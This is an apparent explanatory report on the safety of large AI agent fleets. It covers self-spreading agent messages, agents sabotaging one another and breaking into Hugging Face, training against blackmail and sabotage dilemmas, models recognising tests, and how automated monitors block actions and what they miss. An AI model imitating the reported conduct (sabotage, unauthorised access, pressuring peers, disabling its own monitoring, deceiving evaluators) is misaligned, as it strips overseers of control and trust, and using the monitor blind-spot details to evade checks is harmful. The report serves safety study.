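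Errors were amplified most among agents that couldn't communicate, so the errors can't have spread from one agent to another. The errors went straight into the final answer because nothing compared the agents' work before combining it. The experiment therefore supports checking work more than it supports the spread model. The effect of the arrangement also depended on the task. A coordinator raised performance by 81% in financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel, but halved it in a planning game where each step depended on the one before. The largest groups had nine agents, so the results may not apply to thousands.

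The best evidence that spread can be prevented comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of messages that persuade agents to adopt an idea or goal and pass it on. The study used automated trial and error to make the messages more contagious. In one setting, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then forgot everything about the meeting except what they had saved in files.

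In one analysis, agents passed the message on in 55% of meetings if they had saved it among their core instructions, but in only 17% if they had saved it elsewhere, mostly because they ignored it when they started work again. By the formula, the outbreak grows if agents of the first kind each meet at least two others, or if agents of the second kind each meet at least six. A company could therefore reduce *R* by not letting agents rewrite their own core instructions, even if they meet as many others as before.

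A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to develop messages that could overcome it. Some of the warned agents even persuaded the sender to delete the message. Harmful messages spread less easily than harmless ones, and agents with work to do often forgot to pass them on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in this setting, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Papadopoulos and colleagues found no sign that such ideas spread very successfully on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and concluded that the risk was real but currently limited.

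*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found a problem that is harder to fix, in which agents pass on goals through saved memory and files. An AI auditor reduced it from 71% to 34%, and removing the memory reduced it to 11%. Warnings may also work less well when what spreads doesn't look like an attempt to spread. For example, an agent has less reason to distrust a colleague's useful shortcut than a stranger's request to copy a manifesto.

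### Safe agents in unsafe groups

Anderson's main lesson from recent incidents is that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members. In a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, hackers used a group of Claude agents for a spying campaign. They divided the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, so each agent could do its part without seeing the whole.

This can happen without anyone planning harm. In another of the August experiments, Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to translate a program on a shared computer, each into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Every instruction was legitimate, but the three copies couldn't all succeed.

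The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing work, and disguised their own software as a rival's. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, for up to four hours. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent locked the others out or didn't end at all. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, often after the agents explained their conflicting instructions to one another.

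This is a large improvement, but the Mythos models often locked out the other agents before making peace with them. They were also better at carrying out attacks, so they could do more damage before they stopped. For an unattended fleet, the number of runs with any sabotage would be more useful than the number that ended peacefully.

Agents with a common goal can also get in one another's way. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. As the groups grew, a smaller share of proposed changes made it into the shared code, and the drop was steep for the two older models. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they completed few of them. Many changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

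Newer models merged most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping to their own files, which avoids conflicts but loses most of the benefits of working together. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while sharing much of its code. All the games were still bad. These failures left work unfinished rather than causing harm, but they show that an agent's success rate when working alone is a poor guide to how it will do in a group of 80.

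Groups also make bad decisions when their members hold different facts. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had information of its own that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. With most of the models, groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Mythos 5 groups reached about 85%.

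A preference for agreement can keep a group on the wrong side even when its members have nothing to hide. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups whose members repeatedly chose between two opinions after seeing what all the others had chosen. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the curve

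½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* is the current balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone supports the second opinion to 1 if everyone supports the first. The model's own preference is *h*, and *β* is how strongly it tends to follow the majority. The tanh function gives the curve an S shape. If *β* is 1 or less, a group eventually moves to the side its model prefers. If *β* is higher and the preference is weak, a large majority on the other side can keep the group there.

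With Google's Gemma 3 27B model, more than 60% of the opinion pairs allowed a group to get stuck in this way. For one pair, adding 35 agents that never changed their minds switched a group of 50 to the opposite opinion, and the group kept that opinion after the 35 were removed. But on renewable energy versus fossil fuels, groups using the same model always returned to renewable energy. De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck groups misaligned, although this only means that they held the opposite view from the one they would have reached if they had started evenly split. The agents saw opinions without any arguments or evidence, so the experiment resembles a straw poll more than a team at work.

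The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is Davenport's best-known example of a dangerous swarm. The failure had a shared cause and also spread among the agents. They were taking a test of hacking skills under weaker safeguards than those in OpenAI's public products, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many copies of a very persistent model had run into the same obstacle, and some looked for ways to cheat.

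Once some agents had found a way to communicate, they shared discoveries, divided the work and adopted goals from one another. One agent stopped because it recognised that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems without permission. Another agent then told it to continue and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and has since strengthened its safeguards.

It is unclear how much of the misbehaviour spread from agent to agent. Anderson notes that agents probably found the channel only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged agents that were inclined to misbehave anyway. For the same reason, counting the agents that joined in can't give a reliable *R*. But the group could do more than its members could alone, because agents used weaknesses that others had found. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that copies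 of another developer's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had also used public websites to coordinate across separate tests.

OpenAI had already closed the agents' first channel by accident. In early July, its security team rebuilt the system the agents were using to leave messages and deleted all the messages, without realising how important they were. The next round of tests used the same persistent model and the same unsolved tasks, and by 8 July, agents that were stuck had set up a new channel.

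## Training the model to fail less often

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of one model, so a change to its training would have reached all of them. Training is one of several ways to make a fleet safer. Three questions help to show whether a safety technique will still work as the number of agents grows:

- How does its cost per run change?
- Does it need human time in proportion to the number of runs?
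- Does it miss the same cases as the other safeguards?

Human review does badly on cost and human time, because the millionth run takes a reviewer as long as the first.

Companies usually rely on more than one safeguard, so it matters whether the safeguards miss the same cases. Suppose training alone would prevent 90% of the example fleet's 50 harmful actions a day, and a second safeguard alone would also stop 90%. If the two miss cases independently, one harmful action gets through every two days. If they miss the same cases, five get through every day. The online essay *Returning to ARC* argues that safer training and monitoring will probably break down at around the same point, when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out. This is a judgement about much more capable AI and isn't based on measurement.

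Another essay, *The Sweet Lesson*, argues that safety techniques should improve as developers apply more computing power to them. A technique that does this can still be too expensive for a large fleet. One of the essay's examples is debate between AI assistants, which is meant to become more trustworthy the longer it lasts. If every run needed its own debate, the example fleet would require 500,000 debates a day.

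### What a correction is worth

Training uses money and human time very efficiently, because a company pays for a correction once and every copy of the model gets it. Suppose a correction halves the rate of harmful actions, from one in 10,000 runs to one in 20,000. The developer with 20 runs a day avoids one harmful action every four working years, while the example fleet avoids 25 a day. If each harmful action costs $10,000, the correction saves the developer $2,500 a year and the fleet's owner about $91 million a year.

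AI is also making corrections cheaper to find. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to invent and test training methods. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours, the longest they allowed, would cost $960, plus the cost of the computers that train the model. The $960 comes to about $5 per million runs over a year of the example fleet's work. People still have to choose the tests, but the amount of this work depends on the number of kinds of failure, not the number of runs the fleet does.

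However, every copy also shares any gap in the correction. If a correction works only when instructions are in English, every agent given instructions in Welsh will still fail.

### Whether corrections carry over to new situations

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need corrections that generalise to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which a model had a strong goal and a harmful way to achieve it. In separate dilemmas, the model could blackmail a man who was about to shut it down, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did harm in 22% of these tests on average before the researchers gave it various kinds of extra training.

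| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model does no harm | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The advice conversations looked much less like the tests than the other training data did, because the model used no tools in them and the dilemma was the user's. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it should behave, and without this step the rate was 19%.

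Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test results but not the results of separate audits, so such training can leave most of the problem in place while making it harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training.

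Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures occurred because nearly all of Anthropic's safety training had consisted of chats without tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on patterns it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which might matter to companies that give their agents their own names. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of the stories related to blackmail. In a further experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later training.

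Models can learn different values from the same examples of good behaviour, depending on their earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on different documents about how they should behave. They then gave both models identical alignment training, and the models adopted different values.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, gave a more pessimistic account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because the earlier experiments show that some training generalises well, while Lindsey describes what often happens in practice. His team, which studies how models work internally, now wants to predict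 how training will affect alignment.

Failures can persist through training even when the developer knows about them. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests run without the models' usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in reports on earlier models.

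Chen and colleagues ran the widest test of corrections, covering ten failures that researchers can already measure, such as deception, leaking private information and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each failure, five agents repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five tests. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test secret. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the result on the secret test, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents tried to improve the score on only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

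The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed any. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so the comparison wasn't fair. In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the version that Anthropic released.

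These gains are useful but small when counted in nines. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed. Closing 90% of the gap would cut failures roughly tenfold, which is one nine. In two runs aimed at reducing the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap, or about an eighth of a nine each. The method also depends on having tests that the model fails often enough to show progress. The researchers acknowledge that the agents would have nothing to optimise when failures are unknown or rare.

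### Why each nine is harder than the last

When failures become ten times rarer, developers need ten times as many runs both to collect the same number of examples and to find out whether a change has helped. The table shows how long the whole example fleet would take to do each, if someone noticed every failure. The last column is based on about 50 failures with the old version, which gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if the new version fails half as often.

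| Failure rate per run | Time to collect 100 failures | Time with each version to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 days | 1 day |
| 1 in 1 million | 200 days | 100 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 55 years | 27 years |

A team whose model fails once in 100 runs could try dozens of ideas in a day. If the model failed once in a million runs, the team would need just over six months to compare two versions, and both would probably be out of date by then. A limit of one harmful action a year requires a failure rate about 180 times lower than one in a million.

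Rare failures also give training fewer examples to learn from. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training rewards good results and penalises bad ones. Suppose each training step uses 1,000 attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 is harmful, about 90% of steps contain no harmful action to penalise. At one in a million, 99.9% contain none.

The side effects of corrections also matter more as failures become rarer. Chen and colleagues note that fixing one alignment failure can make another worse. Suppose a correction introduces a new failure in one run in a million. This would add an unnoticeable 1% to total failures in a fleet that already fails once in 10,000 runs, but it would double the total in a fleet that fails once in a million runs.

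The dilemma experiments give a rough idea of how much data another nine might take. Increasing the text from 29 million to 85 million tokens cut harmful behaviour from 3% to 1%, so about three times as much data cut failures to a third. If this continued, each nine would take ten times as much data, and getting from 1% to one in a million would take 850 billion tokens. Two results are far too few for a forecast, and the advice conversations show that a better approach can greatly reduce the amount of text needed.

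Developers can avoid some of the waiting by creating situations in which failures are common. Claude Sonnet 4 did harm in 22% of the dilemmas, so about 450 attempts would produce 100 examples. But 22% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. Suppose one run in 100,000 presents such a dilemma, so the example fleet meets five a day. Cutting the rate from 22% to 1% would reduce these harmful actions from about one a day to one every 20 days. If the fleet's other 49 daily harmful actions had different causes, its total would fall only from 50 to 49. The one-in-100,000 figure is invented, and without a real one nobody can convert the test results into a failure rate for a fleet.

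### Two readings of the trend

Barak thinks it is good news that newer models comply better with their written specifications, and many alignment researchers share his view of current models. For example, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

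Critics of Barak's graphs reply that good behaviour under observation doesn't show that a model will behave well when nobody is looking. One argued that companies keep training against whatever misbehaviour they can see, so their models will come to look aligned whether or not they are. Barak answered that tests and monitoring, though imperfect, limit how far actual behaviour can differ from observed behaviour.

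Some evidence supports the critics. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in its tests, scored 0% for misalignment in one evaluation. According to *Balancing rigor and utility*, an online review of interpretability research, the score rose to 8% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signal that it was in a test. Suppressing the signal may have disturbed the model in other ways, so the 8% may not all be hidden misbehaviour. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into text and found cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so in its answer.

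Suppose tests can reveal only half of the example fleet's harmful actions, and training removes 99% of that half. Measured by the tests, the fleet would improve a hundredfold, but its harmful actions would fall only from 50 a day to about 25. Training against the tests could reduce them to one a year only if at most one in 18,250 of the fleet's current harmful actions were of a kind that the tests miss. Barak's reply is reasonable for common failures, which users would eventually notice, but it offers little reassurance about failures this rare.

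OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra gives some support to each side. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026. People expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

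Both faults are especially dangerous in an unattended agent, yet they appeared in a model meant to be better at unattended work. A newer model is therefore not always better aligned. But OpenAI found the problem before the launch, and a single decision kept the model out of every customer's fleet. The delay was short, since Hong was already trying a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. However, high levels of deception are relatively easy to find, and a model that deceived its users in one run in 100,000 could well have passed the same tests.

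## Automated monitoring

A monitor is an automated system, usually another AI model, that examines what agents do and flags or blocks suspect actions. Because it checks agents while they work, it can catch failures too rare for tests to find. A company can copy monitors as easily as it copies agents, so monitors can cover a fleet far too large for human reviewers. However, they also raise false alarms, which people may have to handle.

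### What a monitor does

Claude Code, for example, uses an automated monitor in place of most permission prompts. According to Anthropic, simple rules first sort the agent's actions. File reads and searches go ahead unchecked because they change nothing, and so do edits inside the user's project because the user can reverse them. The monitor examines most other actions before they take effect, such as running commands, fetching web pages or starting another agent.

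The monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the monitor to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. A separate detector scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control of the agent.

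The monitor then decides in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons at length about the same material. This stage checks the action against more than 20 rules, on things like irreversible deletion, disabling logs and sending internal data to outsiders, and then against what the user asked for. For example, a request to clean up some branches of a project doesn't authorise the agent to delete them in bulk.

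When the monitor blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to continue. A person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If nobody is available, the program ends the session with the task unfinished.

This process fits the definition of real-time failure detection in Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. Automated systems follow an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or pass the case to a person. The report recommends stronger monitoring when the stakes are high, when the action can't be undone, and when the agent has more freedom, such as a lasting memory or a free choice of tools. It also recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps. Claude Code does some checks across steps. When one agent gives work to another,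 the monitor checks the assignment and later reviews everything the second agent did.

Other monitors work offline, reading the record after the agent has acted, so like people who review finished runs, they are too late to prevent harm. Anthropic has extended offline monitoring to most of its staff's use of its most advanced agents.

### Cost and coverage

The cost of monitoring a run doesn't depend on how many other runs there are. If a company doubles its fleet, it pays twice as much for both agents and monitors, and coverage can stay near 100%.

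OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. At that rate, monitoring the example fleet would take as much computing power as running 2,000 more agents. The estimate covers training and evaluation, and OpenAI says the figure varies a lot between tasks. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as the agents themselves.

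Most of the savings in compute come from using large models only where a lightweight check has found something suspicious. At OpenAI, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to larger AI investigators. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a similar design. Having an AI audit every action used 47,800 tokens per run, while auditing only the actions that triggered a lightweight filter used 14,600. But the filtered audit caught 72.8% of unsafe runs, compared with 81.5% for the full audit.

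High coverage also requires connecting the monitor to every place where agents work. Until August 2026, OpenAI mainly monitored the uses it considered most dangerous, such as internal coding agents, and did not cover every training run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. Coverage can also fail by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months on one stream of conversations. Agents can reduce coverage too. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

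### The false-alarm problem

A monitor's false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. If it catches a share *d* of harmful runs, the number of flags is

*N* × [*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*]

where *N* is the number of runs and *r* the failure rate, as before. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful runs and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In the example fleet, it flags 47.5 of the 50 harmful runs a day, but also 500 of the 499,950 harmless ones. Of these 547 flags, only about 9% are real.

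This is still much better than human review alone. Six people who each read 100 runs a day can check all the flags. If they recognise 90% of the correct flags, and the agents wait for their decision, they stop about 43 harmful actions a day. Fifty people reading randomly chosen runs would stop 0.45 a day.

As agents get safer, a much smaller share of the monitor's flags are real. If harmful runs become 100 times rarer, the monitor still raises 500 false alarms a day but catches a harmful run only about once every two days, so only about one flag in 1,000 is real. Each reviewer would see a real flag about every two working weeks, which makes it hard to stay alert.

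A second monitor can recheck flags before they reach a person. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage of the Claude Code monitor wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%, removing about 95% of the false alarms. The second stage also dismissed about 11% of the correct flags, which raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The table includes a case where a second monitor with the same effect rechecks the 95% monitor's flags.

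| Fleet | Harmful runs a day | Flags a day | Share of flags that are real | Reviewers at 100 flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example fleet | 50 | 547 | 9% | 6 |
| Same size, agents 100 times safer | 0.5 | 500 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 100 times larger, agents 100 times safer | 50 | 50,000 | 0.1% | 500 |
| Example fleet, two monitors | 50 | 66 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 times larger, agents 100 times safer, two monitors | 50 | 2,400 | 2% | 24 |

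The larger fleet's agents are safer, so it does no more harm than the example fleet, but its monitors raise 100 times as many false alarms. The second monitor makes the review work manageable, but false alarms still increase with the number of runs. The number of reviewers needed stays constant only if the false-positive rate falls as fast as the number of runs grows.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% is also hard to achieve and to demonstrate. The full audit in *Efficient Auditing* wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs and the cheaper one 5.9%. Even the lower rate would give the example fleet more than 29,000 false alarms a day, enough work for nearly 300 reviewers. The test included only 68 safe runs, so these rates are uncertain. By the rule of three, showing that a monitor's false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 safe runs with no false alarms.

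Claude Code avoids most of the human work by sending blocked actions back to the agent. If the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of the example fleet's 10 million daily actions, it would make 40,000 wrong blocks a day, and about 8% of runs would contain at least one. That rate is plausible for real use, since Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, though some of those blocks are presumably justified. After each wrong block, the agent has to try again, whereas asking a person about all 40,000 would take 400 reviewers.

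### How much deployed monitors miss

A company can count false alarms by reading the flagged runs, but it has no list of the harmful runs its monitor missed. In the example fleet, the monitor would miss 2.5 harmful runs a day among the more than 499,000 it passed. Someone who read 100 of the passed runs a day would find a harmful one about every 2,000 days.

Developers therefore test monitors on actions they already know are harmful, and the results depend heavily on the kind of action. The Claude Code monitor blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that human testers had mostly approved. It did much worse in an independent test reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents vaguely worded maintenance tasks and counted the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to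 have allowed.

| Actions in the test | Number | Missed by Claude Code's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in permission prompts | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of agents overreaching | 52 | 17% |
| Actions beyond the scope of a vague request | 24 | 54% |

Anthropic changed the monitor between some of these tests, and the last two samples are small. But the monitor seems to do best when an action is dangerous no matter who asked for it, and worst when the harm depends on what the user wanted. If the example fleet's harmful actions were all of one kind, the monitor would miss between three and 27 a day, depending on the kind.

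Outside testing can improve a monitor. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, showed Anthropic a set of successful synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave the monitor more information about the systems it was protecting. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the updated monitor caught about half of those it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

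Another outside evaluation tested whether hostile web pages and other content could take control of an agent. None of the 720 attempts against Anthropic's newer models succeeded with the monitor on. This is weak evidence that the monitor works, because only 0.09% succeeded with it off. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% when OpenAI's automated reviewer checked its actions.

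Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those with the automated monitor. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

OpenAI gives no miss rate or false-positive rate for its new internal system, but it aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitor detects a problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This may be fast enough for a slow break-in, but the agent that deleted a company's database took nine seconds. An agent in the example fleet finishes a run every 29 minutes, so many alerts would arrive after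 the run was over.

### Layers and shared blind spots

Two monitors work best when they miss different cases. If each misses 5% of harmful runs and either can stop a run, together they miss 0.25% if their misses are independent, but still 5% if they miss exactly the same runs. In the example fleet, they would miss one harmful action every eight days in the first case and 2.5 a day in the second. Adding the second monitor also raises false alarms from 500 a day to as many as about 1,000. A second monitor that only rechecks the first one's flags reduces false alarms but increases misses.

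Four independent monitors of this kind would reduce the fleet's harmful actions from 50 a day to about one every nine years. But if every monitor misses the same 1% of harmful actions, one gets through every two days no matter how many monitors the company adds. For a large fleet, finding this 1% can be more useful than adding another monitor of the same type.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands allows a rough check of whether human testers and the monitor tend to miss the same commands, because both judged the same set. The monitor missed 116 of the 1,053. The testers would have caught about 16 of those if their catches had been unrelated to the monitor's, but they caught only six. The commands the monitor missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. If each command had needed approval from both, 110 would still have gone through.

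Yang and colleagues found that the monitors in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code often approved actions that went beyond what the user had permitted. In one task, a user asked for old experiment files to be deleted without saying whose. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the monitor approved. Across all the tasks, the three products' monitors approved 54%, 93% and 80% of such actions, respectively. They also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions, and there was no significant evidence that they could distinguish permitted actions from unpermitted ones.

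Stronger models did not solve this. With a stronger model from the same company, the monitors for Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 in 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts and the product treats a refusal as a block. With that model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions in another test, up from 23.

The monitors lacked information that no model could have worked out on its own. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the agent's tool outputs. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence about which files, jobs or services the agent could change, the monitors missed only 8% to 26% of these actions. The agents improved even more with the rules stated, and none tried to exceed the permitted scope in 384 new attempts.

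These results somewhat overstate what a company could expect, because the researchers took the rules from the answer key and a company would have to write its own. But a company can write a rule once and apply it to every run of that type of task, so the work grows with the number of task types rather than the number of agents.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether AI alignment methods also fail together. They compare seven methods with seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals.

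The three methods that take the fewest resources to use today train a model on feedback from people, from another AI or from a weaker model. They share five of the seven weaknesses. A better pair is debate between AIs in front of a judge and direct changes to a model's internal representations. The only clear weakness these two share is that a model may learn dangerous lessons from its alignment training, a problem that affects six of the seven methods.

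Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it contains no measured failure rates. Their table and text also disagree in places. For example, in the table they treat a method where people split hard tasks among AIs as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they write that those AIs may be prone to both. They leave monitoring out of the comparison, but consider it promising as an additional layer because it works so differently from training. That is a good reason to use monitoring alongside training, though a monitor produced by the same training as the agent may share some of its weaknesses.

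### Models that monitor models

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak argues that people can no longer reliably supervise AI at scale, yet alignment is still improving, partly because models can monitor other models. He calls this ability "perhaps the most important piece of good news on AI safety" so far.

Barak also says that this depends on models not scheming or colluding to a very significant degree. A monitor that colluded with the agents could miss nearly all of their deliberate harmful actions, even if it still caught their accidental ones. Because a company usually runs many copies of one monitor, the whole monitoring layer could fail at once. Barak adds that if models began to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard, because they often recognize when they are being tested.

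Later evidence makes the condition look less secure than it did when Barak wrote in March 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and had access to the companies' internal models and records of the models' reasoning. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made these deployments very hard to stop, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

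In July, OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face. In August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring, in remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi. The break-in shows that copies of a model can cooperate in harmful ways without anyone telling them to, which is a reason not to rely on another copy as the only monitor. Neither the break-in nor Altman's remarks show a monitor covering for an agent.

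Simple detectors can reduce this dependence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claimed to have finished a task when they hadn't. For the same amount of human review, basic classifiers based on an agent's word choice found four to eight times as many false claims as the best AI judge, and they ran 3,300 times faster. They also worked on tasks outside their training data. These classifiers have no goals and can't collude, but they need examples of a type of failure before they can recognise it.

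## Repeating work and checking results

Besides monitoring what an agent does, a company can have several agents do the same work and compare their answers, or it can check one agent's answer directly.

### What a vote can remove

In majority voting, several agents attempt the same task separately, and the company uses the answer that most of them give. Suppose each attempt is wrong 1% of the time and errors are independent. Three attempts give a wrong majority only if at least two are wrong, which has a probability of

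3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³

or about 0.03%. This assumes that wrong attempts agree on the same wrong answer. If they don't, there may be no majority, but the company at least knows that something went wrong.

Now suppose a tenth of the errors affect every attempt, perhaps because the instructions are misleading. Then all the attempts are wrong in 0.1% of tasks, and extra votes don't help on those tasks.

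| Attempts | Wrong majority if errors are independent | Wrong majority if a tenth of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

In the example fleet, a three-way vote on every run would cut harmful actions from 50 a day to one every 67 days if errors were independent. If the agents shared a tenth of their errors, five harmful actions a day would still get through, however many agents voted.

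*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares voting with letting one agent think for longer. A single agent's error rate also has a minimum that more thinking can't lower. For the same total cost, voting with enough agents is more accurate if the errors they share are rarer than the errors that remain after one agent thinks for a long time.

Copies of one model make many of the same errors. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among repeated attempts by the same model. With a correlation of *ρ*, any number of attempts is worth at most 1/*ρ* independent ones, which is fewer than two even at 0.53. The correlation arises because some questions are harder than others. If a model usually gets a question right, majority voting corrects its occasional errors. But if it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority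 of three attempts is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong 98%.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

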